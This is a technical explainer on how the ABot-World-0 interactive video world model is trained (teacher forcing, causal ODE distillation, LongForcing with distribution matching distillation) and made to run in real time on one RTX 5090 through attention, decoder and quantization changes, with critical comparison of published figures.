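Suppose a clip has four chunks and the network is training on the third. The software gives it chunks 1 and 2 as clean latent frames from the real recording and adds noise to chunk 3. The network must remove the noise using only the two clean chunks, the keys for chunk 3, the prompt and the reference pictures. It cannot use chunk 4 or its keys. The three latent frames within chunk 3 can exchange information in both directions because the model generates them together.

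A causal mask enforces the restriction. It sets the match score for every forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The softmax then gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero, so no information from chunk 4 can reach chunk 3.

Training on one chunk at a time would waste most of each clip. Zhu and colleagues describe a common shortcut that gives the network a clean and a noisy copy of the clip. The mask lets each noisy chunk use the clean copies of all earlier chunks, so the network can train on every chunk in a single pass, with twice as many tokens. The ABot-World Team doesn't say whether it used this shortcut.

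Some developers prefer an alternative called diffusion forcing, in which the earlier frames are noisy too. Training on imperfect history might help a model cope with its own imperfect output. Zhu and colleagues argue against this method because the history contains finished frames without added noise when the model is in use, so the model is trained on a different task from the one it later performs. They prove that in general its predictions don't match the real distribution of next frames.

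In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, teacher forcing scored 3.343 and diffusion forcing scored 1.583 on VisionReward, an automatic rating that tracks human judgements of video quality. Diffusion forcing did better on one measure, the amount of motion (60 against 50). They attribute this to collapsing videos, in which the picture also changes a lot from frame to frame.

Teacher forcing doesn't remove exposure bias, because the history in training is still real footage. The lab addresses this bias only in the third and last training stage, LongForcing.

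### Jumping to the clean frames

After teacher forcing, the model generates in order but still needs many passes per chunk. The second step, ODE distillation, reduces them to a few.

It relies on a property of diffusion models. Once the network has learned the direction from clean video to noise, generating a chunk means following a path

d*z* / d*s* = *v*(*z*, *s*)

from *s* = 1 down to *s* = 0, where *v* is the network's predicted direction at each point. This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), known as the probability-flow ODE. It contains no randomness. For a given context, the same starting noise always leads to the same clean chunk, although the network may need dozens of small steps to get there. A second network can therefore learn to jump straight from a point on the path to its end.

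The team freezes the model from the first step and uses it to calculate complete paths. It then trains a student to minimize

L = E [ ‖ *f*_θ(*z*_s, *s*, *C*) − sg(*z*₀) ‖² ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *C* is the context, made up of the clean history, the keys for the chunk being generated, the prompt and the reference pictures.
- *z*_s is a noisy version of the chunk, taken from the frozen model's path at noise level *s*.
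- *z*₀ is the clean chunk at the end of the same path.
- *f*_θ is the student, with parameters θ. It receives the noisy chunk, the noise level and the context, and predicts the clean chunk.
- sg means "stop gradient". It makes the software treat *z*₀ as a fixed target that training cannot move.
- ‖ … ‖² is the squared difference, summed over all the numbers in the chunk.
- E is the average over noise levels, paths and contexts.

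In the single-number example, a path might pass through 0.5 at *s* = 0.5 and end at 2. The student receives 0.5 and the context. If it predicts 1.6, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and training moves the prediction towards 2.

The student's first jump from pure noise is rarely good enough, so models of this type usually add a smaller amount of noise to the result and jump again. Each new jump corrects some of the previous one's errors.

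In this step, the ABot-World Team follows a method that Zhu and colleagues used on their own smaller model. Zhu and colleagues took clean history from existing videos and had the causal model generate the next chunk from noise. On each path from noise to finished chunk, they saved the chunk only at the noise levels that the finished student would use. The student then trained for 1,000 steps on 3,000 of these paths.

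### Why the target must come from a causal model

Earlier methods took the target *z*₀ from the bidirectional teacher, which produces the best video. According to *Causal Forcing++* (2026), CausVid trained its causal student on paths from a bidirectional model. Its successor, Self Forcing, kept the bidirectional paths for the first stage but changed the later training so that the student trained on its own output.

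Zhu and colleagues showed that this first step is flawed because it can give the causal student different targets for the same input. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at a kerb and will have moved either left or right in frame 10. The bidirectional teacher denoises all frames together, so the noise in frames 11 to 50 helps determine which way he goes. The student has no access to those frames. Two training examples can therefore have the same history and the same noisy frame 10, but one target shows the pedestrian on the left and the other shows him on the right.

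The squared loss then has a bad solution. Consider one pixel where the coat appears in half of the targets (value 0) and a pale wall appears in the other half (value 1). If the student predicts *g*, its average loss is

½ (*g* − 0)² + ½ (*g* − 1)²

The average loss is smallest at *g* = ½, where it equals ¼. Either correct answer gives ½. So the student minimizes its loss by painting a grey smear in both places, and the video looks blurred. In general, the student learns the average of all targets compatible with its input.

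Using a causal model as the source removes the ambiguity, because the path depends only on the context and the noise in the current chunk, and the student has both. Different noise patterns can send the pedestrian left or right, but each noisy chunk has a single correct endpoint. Zhu and colleagues call this condition frame-level injectivity. They prove that a bidirectional source violates it whenever other frames have any influence on the clean version of a frame, and bidirectional models are designed to let frames influence each other.

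Averages are harmful in ODE distillation because the average is the predicted picture itself. Ordinary diffusion training also makes the network predict averages, but each average only determines a small step, and the next prediction starts from a cleaner picture in which one of the options has become more likely.

Keyboard control adds to the problem because the bidirectional teacher receives the keys for the whole clip. A turn the user makes two seconds later could therefore influence the current frame, and a student trained on such targets would have to average over turns it can't predict. The ABot-World Team doesn't discuss this case separately, but its causal targets prevent it because they depend only on information available during live use.

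The team did not repeat the comparison on its own model, so the evidence for this choice comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained two students that differed in the source of the ODE targets and then gave both the same final training. They scored the results on 100 prompts with a lot of movement:

| Generation | Source of the ODE targets | Motion (Dynamic Degree) | Quality (VisionReward) | Following the prompt |
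| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In chunks of three latent frames | Bidirectional model | 24 | 3.330 | 38 |
| In chunks of three latent frames | Causal model | 68 | 6.326 | 56 |
| One latent frame at a time | Bidirectional model | 2 | 1.951 | −4 |
| One latent frame at a time | Causal model | 64 | 6.204 | 42 |

The students with bidirectional targets produced videos with very little motion, and almost none when they generated one latent frame at a time. These differences probably overstate the benefit of the causal version. The published Self Forcing model, which also used bidirectional targets, scored 57 for motion and 5.820 for quality, far better than the version Zhu and colleagues trained for this comparison. The causal version scored 68 and 6.326. In a small study, ten people ranked the videos of all the tested models, and the causal version had an average rank of 1.64, against 2.87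 for Self Forcing.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Zhu and colleagues started from a bidirectional model that already worked in a few steps, which left the loss of access to later frames as the only obstacle. The final training stage did not make up for that loss, which suggests that the problem has to be solved earlier. In the second, they replaced ODE distillation with consistency distillation, a related method that trains the student to make matching predictions from neighbouring points on a path. Causal targets again scored much higher on quality, at 1.798 against −7.983.

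They also tried skipping ODE distillation and going straight from teacher forcing to the final stage. This worked better than starting from bidirectional targets, but the videos contained abrupt glitches. So the distillation step itself seems worth having, separately from the choice of targets.

All these tests used a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, five-second clips at 832 × 480 and no keyboard input. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on any of these conditions, so the effect should go in the same direction in ABot-World-0, though it may be larger or smaller.

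The argument also doesn't rule out using bidirectional models later in training. Zhu and colleagues use one in their final stage, and the lab uses one in LongForcing. Training at that point compares the overall distribution of the student's videos with the teacher's instead of assigning a fixed target to each noisy chunk, so the student has no targets to average.

### The number of denoising steps

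The technical report describes the released student as a "few-step" model but doesn't give the number of steps. Neither does the model card from AMAP CV Lab or YiYiXu's page for the Diffusers version. The card names two settings files that come with the code, *long_forcing_dmd.yaml* and *default_config.yaml*, which are the obvious places to look. Four steps is a reasonable guess, since the lab built on the public code for Causal Forcing, which includes a four-step model.

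Each step is a full pass through the DiT, so fewer steps usually mean a shorter wait but a rougher picture. *ForgeWM* (2026), which describes a similar staged training for Minecraft video, offers separate students for one, two and four steps. Its one-step student can also refine a saved draft to four-step quality after the session, so the player's recording looks better than the live video.

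## Keeping a long session from degrading

After ODE distillation, the student can generate a chunk in a few passes, but it has trained only on clean history. From the second chunk of a live session, it continues its own output, so its errors can build up and cause drift.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose the only fault is that colours come out too strong, and call the excess in chunk *n* *e*ₙ. Each chunk passes on some multiple *a* of the previous chunk's excess and adds a fresh error *b*:

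*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a* *e*ₙ + *b*

At 16 frames per second there are 80 chunks in a minute. If the fresh error is 0.1% per chunk, the result depends almost entirely on *a*:

| *a* | Excess after one minute | Excess after one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 480% |
| 1.05 | 97% | Meaninglessly large |

Training on real recordings teaches the student to make *b* small but does nothing about *a*, because the history in training has no excess to pass on. Making *b* smaller doesn't help much. If *a* is 1.05 and the fresh error shrinks to a tenth, the picture still reaches the same 97%, just 35 seconds later. To run for hours, a model has to learn to pull a damaged picture back towards normal, which means getting *a* below 1.

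Real drift involves many faults at once. Besides the changes of identity and slowing motion described earlier, *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* reports measurements of three faults in the picture itself: oversaturated colour, blur and repeated patches, such as one clump of leaves spreading over a whole hedge. Frozen motion probably sustains itself the same way excess colour does. Once the window holds several nearly identical frames, another one is a likely continuation.

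Training on clean history may not be the only cause of degradation. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that colour shifts and blur still appear in models trained on their own output.

### Training on the model's own output

The best-known remedy is Self Forcing, from 2025, in which the student generates a whole video during training just as it would in use. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) writes one round of this as

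x̂ᵢ = G_θ(zᵢ; sg(C_<i), c)

Cᵢ = G_θ^KV(x̂ᵢ; sg(C_<i), c)

In the first line, the student G_θ turns noise zᵢ into chunk x̂ᵢ, using the prompt c and the cache C_<i of its earlier chunks. In the second line, the same network processes the finished chunk and adds its keys and values to the cache. The student generates the next chunk from this cache, including any faults in it.

The stop-gradient sg keeps memory use manageable, but it also limits what the student can learn. If chunk 8 comes out badly because chunk 3 was slightly too red, training on that error adjusts how the student generates chunk 8 from a reddish history, but not how it generates chunk 3.

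Several denoising passes per chunk would also take up a lot of memory. *Solaris* (2026), which describes a multiplayer world model for Minecraft, explains how Self Forcing avoids this. In each training step, the software picks a noise level at random, stops denoising every chunk there, and estimates the clean chunk with a single jump:

x̂₀ = x_σ − σ v_θ(x_σ, σ)

This calculation turned 0.5 into 2 in the single-number example above. Over many training steps, the student gets corrections at every noise level it will use.

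The corrections come from a bidirectional teacher, and most such teachers can only handle clips of a few seconds. *LoL* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Self Forcing therefore keeps a video steady for about as long as the teacher's clips. Two later methods, LongLive and Self-Forcing++, let the student generate much longer videos and have the teacher correct them one short window at a time. In Cui and colleagues' tests on 100-second videos, Self-Forcing++ scored 54 for amount of motion and Self Forcing scored 26. Both later methods stopped at 4 minutes and 15 seconds because they ran out of position numbers and decoding memory.

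### Keeping the first frames in the cache

A second remedy is to keep the first few frames, called attention sinks, in the cache permanently, so that every new chunk can refer to a picture without accumulated errors. Adding them takes little computation and requires no teacher. But *Deep Forcing* (Yi, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple version reduced picture quality and slowed motion.

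Cui and colleagues found another fault, which they call sink-collapse, in which the video suddenly jumps back to its opening scene and continues from there. In both LongLive and Self-Forcing++, this happened at latent frames 132 and 201, whatever the prompt or starting noise. With playback at 16 frames per second, the jumps come 33 and 50 seconds into the video.

The cause is the rotary position system, RoPE, which uses many rotation speeds at once. They measure how far the rotations line up at a distance of Δ latent frames with

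C(Δ) = | (1/K) Σᵢ e^(jωᵢΔ) |

Here K is the number of rotation speeds, ωᵢ is one of those speeds, and *j* is the square root of −1. Each term is an arrow of length one. At distance zero, all the arrows point the same way and C is 1. At most larger distances, they point in different directions and nearly cancel, but at certain distances many of them nearly line up again, and the network treats the opening frames as if they were recent. Attention normally runs several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the jump occurs when this happens in nearly all the heads at once.

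The fix gives each head slightly different rotation speeds, so that the heads no longer fail together. In LongLive, this reduced the largest sudden drop in distance from the opening frames from 73 to 17, while the motion score stayed at about 35. Compressing the position numbers reduced the drop to 5, but the motion score fell to 0.35, leaving the video nearly still.

ABot-World-0 should avoid this fault because it renumbers positions within its moving window as the session goes on. Its reference pictures are also anchors, but the team's objection to anchoring hardly applies to them because they show the character and don't fix the scenery.

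### Teachers with a longer time span

A third approach is to lengthen the teacher's clips. A teacher that processes only five seconds at a time can miss slow drift. If a wall steadily becomes 10% redder over a minute, it changes by less than 1% in any five-second window, and a wall that is too red throughout a clip may look like an ordinary red wall. A teacher that processes the whole minute at once can compare the wall with its original colour.

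The computation required rises steeply with video length. At ABot-World-0's resolution and 16 frames per second, five seconds of video takes 17,600 tokens and a minute takes 211,200. Full attention compares every token with every other, so the longer clip needs 144 times as many comparisons. The teacher also has to be good at long clips, which requires long, well-labelled recordings. Context Forcing, an earlier method that the ABot-World Team cites, combines a long-context teacher with a memory split into slow and fast parts.

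LongForcing combines a longer teacher with training on the student's own output. The teacher is used only during training, so LongForcing needs no extra memory when the model runs.

### LongForcing step by step

The ABot-World Team describes this stage in words and prints no formula for it. It names the method that supplies the correction, distribution matching distillation (DMD), which Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, developed for still images. Combining the two accounts gives this sequence:

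1. The student generates a long rollout from a starting picture, a list of keys, a prompt and reference pictures, using its own earlier chunks as history.
2. The software adds a random amount of noise to the finished rollout.
3. The long-span teacher estimates what the clean video should be.
4. A second network, which starts as a copy of the teacher and then trains on the student's videos, makes its own estimate from the same noisy rollout.
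5. The difference between the two estimates determines how the software adjusts the student.
6. The second network trains on the new rollout, so that it keeps up with the student as the student changes.

The second network learns what the student tends to generate. Suppose one number in a late chunk stands for the redness of a wall, and the student has generated 0.70. After the noise is added, the teacher estimates a clean value of 0.62. The second network has learned that this student's walls turn red late in a session, so it estimates 0.69. The difference is 0.07, so training moves the student towards generating a less red wall. If both networks estimated 0.62, training would not correct the student, however unusual the wall was.

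No recording exists of the street the student generates, so the teacher can't provide a correct version of the chunk to copy. Assuming the team kept the conditions it used in the teacher's own training, the teacher also receives the key presses. It would then assign a low probability to a rollout in which L is pressed but the view stays still, even if every frame looked good.

### The gradient

DMD tries to make the distribution of the student's videos, p_fake, match the teacher's, p_real. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

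D_KL = E [ log p_fake(x) − log p_real(x) ]

where x is a video from the student and E is the average over such videos. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a video, but training only needs to know how the divergence changes with the student's parameters θ. Yin and colleagues approximate this gradient as

∇_θ D_KL ≃ E [ w_t α_t ( s_fake(x_t, t) − s_real(x_t, t) ) dG/dθ ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

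- x_t is the student's output after noise has been added at level *t*. It equals α_t x plus random noise of size σ_t.
- s_real and s_fake are scores. A score is the direction in which a noisy video would have to change to become more probable, under the teacher's distribution or the student's.
- dG/dθ describes how the student's output changes when its parameters change.
- w_t is a weight that keeps the corrections at a similar size across noise levels.

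A diffusion model supplies its score almost for free. If μ(x_t, t) is its estimate of the clean video, then

s(x_t, t) = −( x_t − α_t μ(x_t, t) ) / σ_t²

Subtracting one score from the other cancels x_t, which leaves

s_fake − s_real = α_t ( μ_fake − μ_real ) / σ_t²

So the correction is proportional to the difference between the two clean estimates, as in the example of the wall.

Without noise, the teacher's score would be unreliable, because the student's damaged videos look unlike anything in the teacher's training data. Adding noise blurs the distributions of the student's videos and the training data until they overlap, so the teacher can give a usable direction.

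Using only the teacher's score would also cause problems. In a small test by Yin and colleagues, it drew all the student's samples towards the nearest peak of the teacher's distribution. Subtracting the student's score spread the samples out, but they still covered only one of two peaks. Yin and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss that compares the student's output with saved pairs of noise and finished pictures. The ABot-World Team mentions no such loss. Its ODE distillation used similar pairs, but in an earlier step, so they would no longer constrain the student during LongForcing.

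The formula above is for a student that works in one pass. When the student takes several passes, *R_dm* (2026) replaces the pure noise at the student's input with a partly denoised video from its own earlier passes. Self Forcing uses this kind of loss on the whole sequence of chunks, and LongForcing presumably does the same on a longer sequence.

### What the team hasn't published

The technical report doesn't give the teacher's time span or the length of the training rollouts, but the training horizon must be under a minute because the report describes the 60-second evaluation as going beyond it. The report also doesn't specify whether the teacher scores the whole rollout or one part at a time, how often the second network trains, or how many training steps the stage took.

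The public settings file *long_forcing_dmd.yaml* may contain the student's window size and denoising steps. But it may not contain the training settings, despite its name. The lab's model card mentions it only as a place to set the paths to the model files, and it comes with code for running the student, which doesn't need the teacher. You can't tell the teacher's time span from the merged weights either.

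### The 60-second comparison

The team compared LongForcing with a version of Causal Forcing adapted to its own model, running both under the same protocol. Both students trained on their own rollouts and finished with DMD. The stated difference is that the teacher's supervision covered a longer time span in LongForcing.

The team scored every frame of 60-second rollouts in four ways and averaged the results over the test set:

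| Measure | What it detects | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer | General loss of quality | Higher |
| Share of highly saturated pixels | Colours that are too strong | Lower |
| Perceptual blur score | Loss of sharpness | Lower |
| Patch repeat ratio | The same texture copied across the picture | Lower |

The gap between the baseline and LongForcing widens with time. In the second half of the minute, the baseline's HPSv3 score falls steadily while its saturation, blur and repetition rise. LongForcing's HPSv3 score stays higher, and its other three measures stay lower.

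This is the best evidence for the method because the baseline already trains on its own output, so that alone can't explain the improvement. But ABot-World-0 doesn't state whether the two versions had equal computing power or equally long training rollouts, so some of the gain may come from more training instead of a better teacher. It also doesn't report the number of test videos or how much the results varied between them.

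None of the four measures detects frozen motion, so a sharp, well-coloured still picture could score well on all of them for the full minute. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the video keeps responding to key presses.

### From an hour to a day

For longer sessions, the technical report provides no measurements, only strips of timestamped frames from five hour-long rollouts and four on the scale of a day. One of the day-long examples follows a white-haired hunter up a rocky slope under a stormy sky. The team writes that the scenes stay recognizable and the motion continues, with no collapse at the sampled times.

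A strip of frames can show that the picture hasn't turned to noise, but not what happened between those frames, such as a jump back to an earlier scene, or whether a turn followed a key press. The team also doesn't say how many long sessions it ran to get these nine examples.

On 3 August, Amap (2026) announced that the model had run for 24 hours on one consumer graphics card. The announcement gives no speed. At 13.269 frames per second, the rate of the default 8-bit version on an RTX 5090, the session would contain

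13.269 × 86,400 = about 1.15 million frames

1.15 million / 12 = about 95,500 chunks

Such a session is more than 1,400 times as long as the student's training horizon, which was under a minute. Even a slow build-up of errors would ruin the picture long before the end, so if the picture is still good then, the student must be correcting errors about as fast as it makes them, as in the first row of the table at the start of this section.

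It is unclear whether the session used new weights. Amap wrote of "the new training" and an "updated" model, but named no new file or version. The announcement also credited LongForcing, which the model released on 9 July already used, and the July technical report already contained day-long examples. The announcement may therefore describe the July weights running for longer. If the upload history of *diffusion_pytorch_model.safetensors* on Hugging Face shows a different version after 9 July, the lab changed the weights.

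### Stability, control and memory

Over a long session, a model can succeed or fail separately at three things: keeping the picture from collapsing, following the user's key presses, and keeping places the same when the user returns to them. For example, if a street stays clear but slides past at a constant speed whatever the user presses, the video is stable but uncontrolled. If the video stays clear and follows every key but shows a new row of houses each time the user turns around, it is stable and controlled but has no memory.

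The bounded cache lets ABot-World-0 run all day without keeping its early frames. At each step, the student uses the recent window, the current keys, the prompt, the reference pictures and fresh noise. To keep the picture good, it only has to turn one good window into another, so it doesn't need anything from ten minutes ago. Discarding old frames even helps a little, because their errors go too unless they have been copied into newer frames.

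The software discards the information it needs to redraw a place when the user returns. If the frames showing a blue door have dropped out of the window by the time the user turns back, nothing in the input specifies that the door was blue. The ABot-World Team doesn't give the size of its window. The models that Cui and colleagues tested kept 12 latent frames, or three seconds of video at 16 frames per second. Cui and colleagues list memory over several hours as an unsolved problem.

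The "recognizable scene structure" in the day-long examples therefore means that a rocky slope still looks like a rocky slope, though not necessarily the same one.

Press coverage can blur this distinction. 钟 (2026), in *高德发布通用世界模型工坊ABot-World Studio，5090单卡可小时级生成交互式3D世界*, credits ABot-World Studio with permanent memory and sessions of over an hour. The permanent memory comes from the 3D scenes that users can save on the website. The video model doesn't store the streets it generates as 3D scenes.

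### Do other models last only a minute?

In July, Amap wrote that existing video-generation models typically degrade after about a minute. In August, it narrowed the claim to most interactive world models and gave a range of 30 seconds to one minute.

The July version was already wrong when it appeared, because in January Cui and colleagues had presented a continuous 12-hour video of a wingsuit flyer in a mountain valley. Their model has 1.3 billion parameters and runs at about 16 frames per second on one GPU. However, it doesn't accept control signals, and their speed tests used an H100, a data-centre card. Their quality scores come only from 75-second and 100-second videos, so the 12-hour video is a demonstration, like Amap's.

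Some interactive models are counterexamples too. According to *蚂蚁灵波世界模型2.0正式发布* (2026), a report from the Chinese gaming site 3DM, the first LingBot-World stayed stable for nearly ten minutes, and LingBot-World 2.0, released the same day as ABot-World-0, ran for an hour in a stress test without visible loss of quality. The 2.0 paper, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), describes a final training stage that also suppresses drift, and calls the model drift-free over any length of time. In January, *Advancing Open-source World Models* rated three of six interactive models, including LingBot-World, as having a long generation horizon.

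A limit of one minute is about right for some methods, including the team's own baseline, which declined in the second half of its 60-second test, but other systems could run longer in July or August. None of those other demonstrations matches Amap's combination of live control, a consumer card and a full day of running. All of these figures come from the developers' own tests or from reports of them.

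### Checking a long session

Anyone with the released model can run a better test than looking at a strip of selected frames. The example code in YiYiXu's *ABot-World-0-5B-LF-Diffusers* fixes the random seed, takes a prepared list of keys and can return each chunk as soon as it is finished, so a tester can repeat a session and save the video as it runs. At that version's 12 frames per second, an hour of video needs 3,600 keyboard lists.

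Before starting, write down the version of the weights, the numerical precision, the seed, the prompt and all the pictures. Then prepare a route that repeats the same short tests every ten minutes, with ordinary walking in between:

| Property | Keys for the test | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | W for 20 chunks | Saturation, sharpness and movement between frames stay close to their values in the first minute |
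| Control | No keys, then L, then J, for five chunks each | The view stays still, turns right, then turns left by a similar amount |
| Memory | L until a landmark leaves the view, a pause, then J until it should be back | The same landmark returns with the same shape and colour |

The stability test has to check for movement, since a frozen picture would pass the other checks. Plotting each frame's distance from the first frame over the whole session, as Cui and colleagues do, also helps, because a sudden drop suggests that the video has jumped back to its opening scene.

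The memory test can start with a pause of one chunk and double it each time. The longest pause after which the landmark still returns gives a rough measure of how far back the model can draw on its history. The keys don't specify an angle, so it helps to look a little to either side before counting the landmark as lost. A shop sign or an oddly shaped tree works better as a landmark than a plain wall, because the model could generate a similar wall by chance.

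Testers should save the full video around each test and monitor graphics memory, which should stay level once the window is full. They should repeat the session with several starting pictures and seeds, and count every run, including failures. If time is short, five one-hour runs from different pictures are more informative than one five-hour run, because a single picture may happen to suit the model.

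## Reaching real-time speed on one RTX 5090

After distillation, the student needs only a few denoising passes per chunk, but its original form doesn't fit on the RTX 5090. The ABot-World Team solved this mostly by changing the software that runs the trained network. Memory use has to stay below the card's 32 GB, and to run at 16 frames per second, the card has to generate and decode each 12-frame chunk within 750 milliseconds.

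### The seven configurations

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* lists measurements for seven configurations on one RTX 5090. Times below are in milliseconds per chunk, and memory is peak usage in GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB).

| Configuration | DiT time | VAE time | FPS | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | – | – | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SageAttention2 | – | – | Out of memory | Out of memory |
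| SageAttention2, LightVAE | 1191.1 | 78.3 | 9.117 | 20.491 |
| SageAttention2, LightVAE, FP8 | 845.2 | 76.0 | 12.405 | 15.925 |
| SageAttention2, LightVAE, FP8, Fast-RoPE | 786.9 | 71.7 | 13.269 | 19.281 |
| SageAttention2, LightVAE, MXFP6, Fast-RoPE | 718.3 | 86.0 | 14.098 | 18.287 |
| SageAttention2, LightVAE, MXFP4, Fast-RoPE | 638.8 | 73.0 | 15.831 | 17.148 |

The team's default precision is FP8, so with Fast-RoPE a user should expect about 13.3 frames per second. The model card from AMAP CV Lab advertises "720P, 16 FPS, 1.2s latency, and 19GB GPU memory" without naming a precision, and these figures don't all come from the same row:

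| Headline | Where it comes from | Default setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 FPS | MXFP4, rounded up from 15.8 | 13.3 FPS |
| 19 GB | FP8 with Fast-RoPE, 19.3 GiB (20.7 GB) | The same |
| 1.2 s | No stated configuration | About 1.4 s on average, as calculated below |
| 720P | 1280 × 704 in every row, 16 lines short of standard 720p | The same |

The technical report does explain that its summary describes a range of settings. The model card has no such note.

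The difference between 13.3 and 16 frames per second is visible. At 16, a video player would use up the default version's frames faster than the card could supply them, since a minute of video would take 72 seconds to generate. The default version can sustain the 12 frames per second in YiYiXu's example.

### SageAttention2

The first change is to replace the program that computes attention. *SageAttention2* (2024) presents a way to compare queries and keys as 4-bit whole numbers, which a graphics card can multiply much faster than 16-bit numbers.

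Four bits allow only 16 different values, so a single large number can ruin the rest. Suppose one entry is close to 70 in every key, while the others lie between −1 and 1. To reach 70 in seven steps, each step has to be 10, and all the small entries round to zero. The method therefore subtracts the average key first. If **k̄** is that average, the match between query *i* and key *j* becomes

query*ᵢ* · (key*ⱼ* − **k̄**) = query*ᵢ* · key*ⱼ* − query*ᵢ* · **k̄**

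The last term is the same for every *j*, and subtracting the same number from all the matches before the softmax doesn't change the attention weights. The entry near 70 is now close to zero, so the steps can be small enough to preserve the other entries.

On the previous-generation RTX 4090, *SageAttention2* ran about three times as fast as FlashAttention2, a widely used attention program, with negligible loss in the measured quality of generated text, images and video. The precaution against large values seems to matter, since an 8-bit version of FlashAttention3 noticeably degraded generated video in the same paper's tests on data-centre GPUs.

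Every configuration that runs already includes SageAttention2, so the table can't show how much ABot-World-0 gained from it. SageAttention2 makes attention faster but doesn't shrink the network's weights or the video decoder, so the second configuration still runs out of memory.

### The smaller decoder

The third configuration is the first to run. It replaces the Wan2.2 decoder with LightVAE, a simplified and pruned version whose design follows TAEHV, a family of very small video decoders. The download includes a small decoder file, *taew2_2.pth*, alongside the full Wan2.2 VAE.

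A decoder can need working memory far larger than its file size. It enlarges a grid of 80 × 44 positions in stages towards 1280 × 704, and its inner layers store many numbers at each position for several video frames at once. The DiT's weights (10 GB at 16 bits per weight) and the cache of recent frames take up memory at the same time.

The team doesn't report how much memory the failed configurations needed, but the table implies a lower limit. The third configuration peaks at 20.5 GiB on a card with roughly 32, so the original decoder must have added more than 11 GiB, assuming nothing else changed between the runs. The 16-bit version of *LongLive-2.0* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is built on the same base model, needs a similar total of 36.4 GB, although it probably keeps a longer history.

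The table doesn't show whether the smaller decoder is necessary, because FP8 saves another 4.6 GiB and the team didn't publish a run with FP8 and the original decoder. But the smaller decoder also saves time. Chen and colleagues took 26.6 seconds to produce a 16-second video with the standard decoder on a data-centre GPU. At 24 frames per second, the base model's usual rate, about 11 of those seconds were spent on work other than denoising, presumably mostly decoding. That is around 29 milliseconds per frame, compared with 6 for LightVAE on the desktop card.

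A small decoder may lose fine texture or produce more flicker, and the team does not compare its output with the original's. According to a note in the diffusers code, decoding each chunk independently also produces artifacts, because the VAE relies on information from earlier frames. YiYiXu's version therefore gives the decoder the previous chunk as context.

### FP8

The next change is to quantize the DiT's linear layers, which multiply each token's list of numbers by large grids of weights. With 5 billion weights and 2,640 tokens in a chunk, one denoising pass takes around 13 trillion multiplications. Quantization uses fewer bits to store each number, so the card moves less data and can do the arithmetic on faster circuits.

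FP8 uses eight bits per number instead of 16. In its most common form, one bit holds the sign, four hold the power of two, and three place the number between that power and the next. Rounding changes a typical number by a few per cent at most. For example, 0.90 becomes 0.875. The team leaves the VAE and the text encoder at higher precision because they are more sensitive to rounding.

FP8 reduces the DiT's time per chunk from 1,191 to 845 milliseconds and raises the frame rate by 36%. The 8-bit arithmetic speeds up the linear layers but not attention or other operations, so the time falls by less than half. If it exactly doubled the linear layers' speed, those layers took about 58% of the original 1,191 milliseconds.

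Storing 5 billion weights in one byte each instead of two should save 5 GB (4.66 GiB) of memory, which is close to the measured saving of 4.57 GiB.

### Fast-RoPE and the extra 3.4 GiB

Fast-RoPE speeds up RoPE, the rotation that encodes when each frame occurred. Its first part renumbers positions within the moving window. The team says this avoids repeating some of the rotation work across the whole visible history as the window moves, but doesn't describe the exact procedure.

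The second part is a faster program for the rotation itself, written in Triton, a language for programming graphics cards. The lab credits this code to Helios, an open-source project, in its model card. Together the two changes save 58 milliseconds per chunk and raise the frame rate by 7%.

Peak memory rises from 15.9 to 19.3 GiB in the same step. The team says peak memory depends on the complete runtime configuration, not on any single operation. This is true but doesn't identify what takes up the extra 3.4 GiB, and there is no obvious reason a faster way to rotate numbers would need that much memory.

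The software may keep both rotated and unrotated copies of the cached keys, or the team may have changed which parts of the model stay on the card between the two runs. A memory profile of the released code, with Fast-RoPE on and off, would probably show the cause. The 19.3 GiB in the headline shouldn't be taken as the minimum for an 8-bit version, because the slightly slower configuration without Fast-RoPE ran in 15.9 GiB.

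### MXFP6 and MXFP4

The last two configurations replace FP8 with 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number in MXFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To cover a useful range, the format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. Each weight's value is its 4-bit number times its block's scale.

The scale in MXFP4 has to be a power of two, which causes extra rounding errors. NVFP4, the Nvidia format that Chen and colleagues use, has blocks of 16 and a finer choice of scales. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.90. NVFP4 can use a scale of about 0.15, so that 0.90 falls on the top value of 6. In MXFP4, a scale of 0.125 only reaches 0.75, and the next one up is 0.25. With that scale, four weights from the block come out as follows:

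| Original | FP8 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.3125 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| −0.13 | −0.125 | −0.15 | −0.125 |
| 0.02 | 0.0195 | 0 | 0 |

Both 4-bit formats round the smallest weight to zero, and MXFP4 also changes the largest by 11%. Errors of this size can partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, so 4-bit networks can still work.

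Compared with the default, MXFP6 saves 69 milliseconds of DiT time per chunk and raises the frame rate by 6%, while MXFP4 saves 148 milliseconds and raises it by 19%. MXFP6 would have done slightly better if its decoding time hadn't risen from 72 to 86 milliseconds. Both rows use the same decoder and the team doesn't explain the increase, so differences of 10 or 15 milliseconds between rows may just be variation between runs.

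Memory falls by 1.0 GiB with MXFP6 and 2.1 GiB with MXFP4. Including the shared scales, each weight takes 6.25 bits in MXFP6 and 4.25 bits in MXFP4, which should save 1.0 and 2.2 GiB. So the smaller weights account for nearly all the savings from quantization, and the extra memory that appeared with Fast-RoPE remains.

### Moving parts of the model off the card

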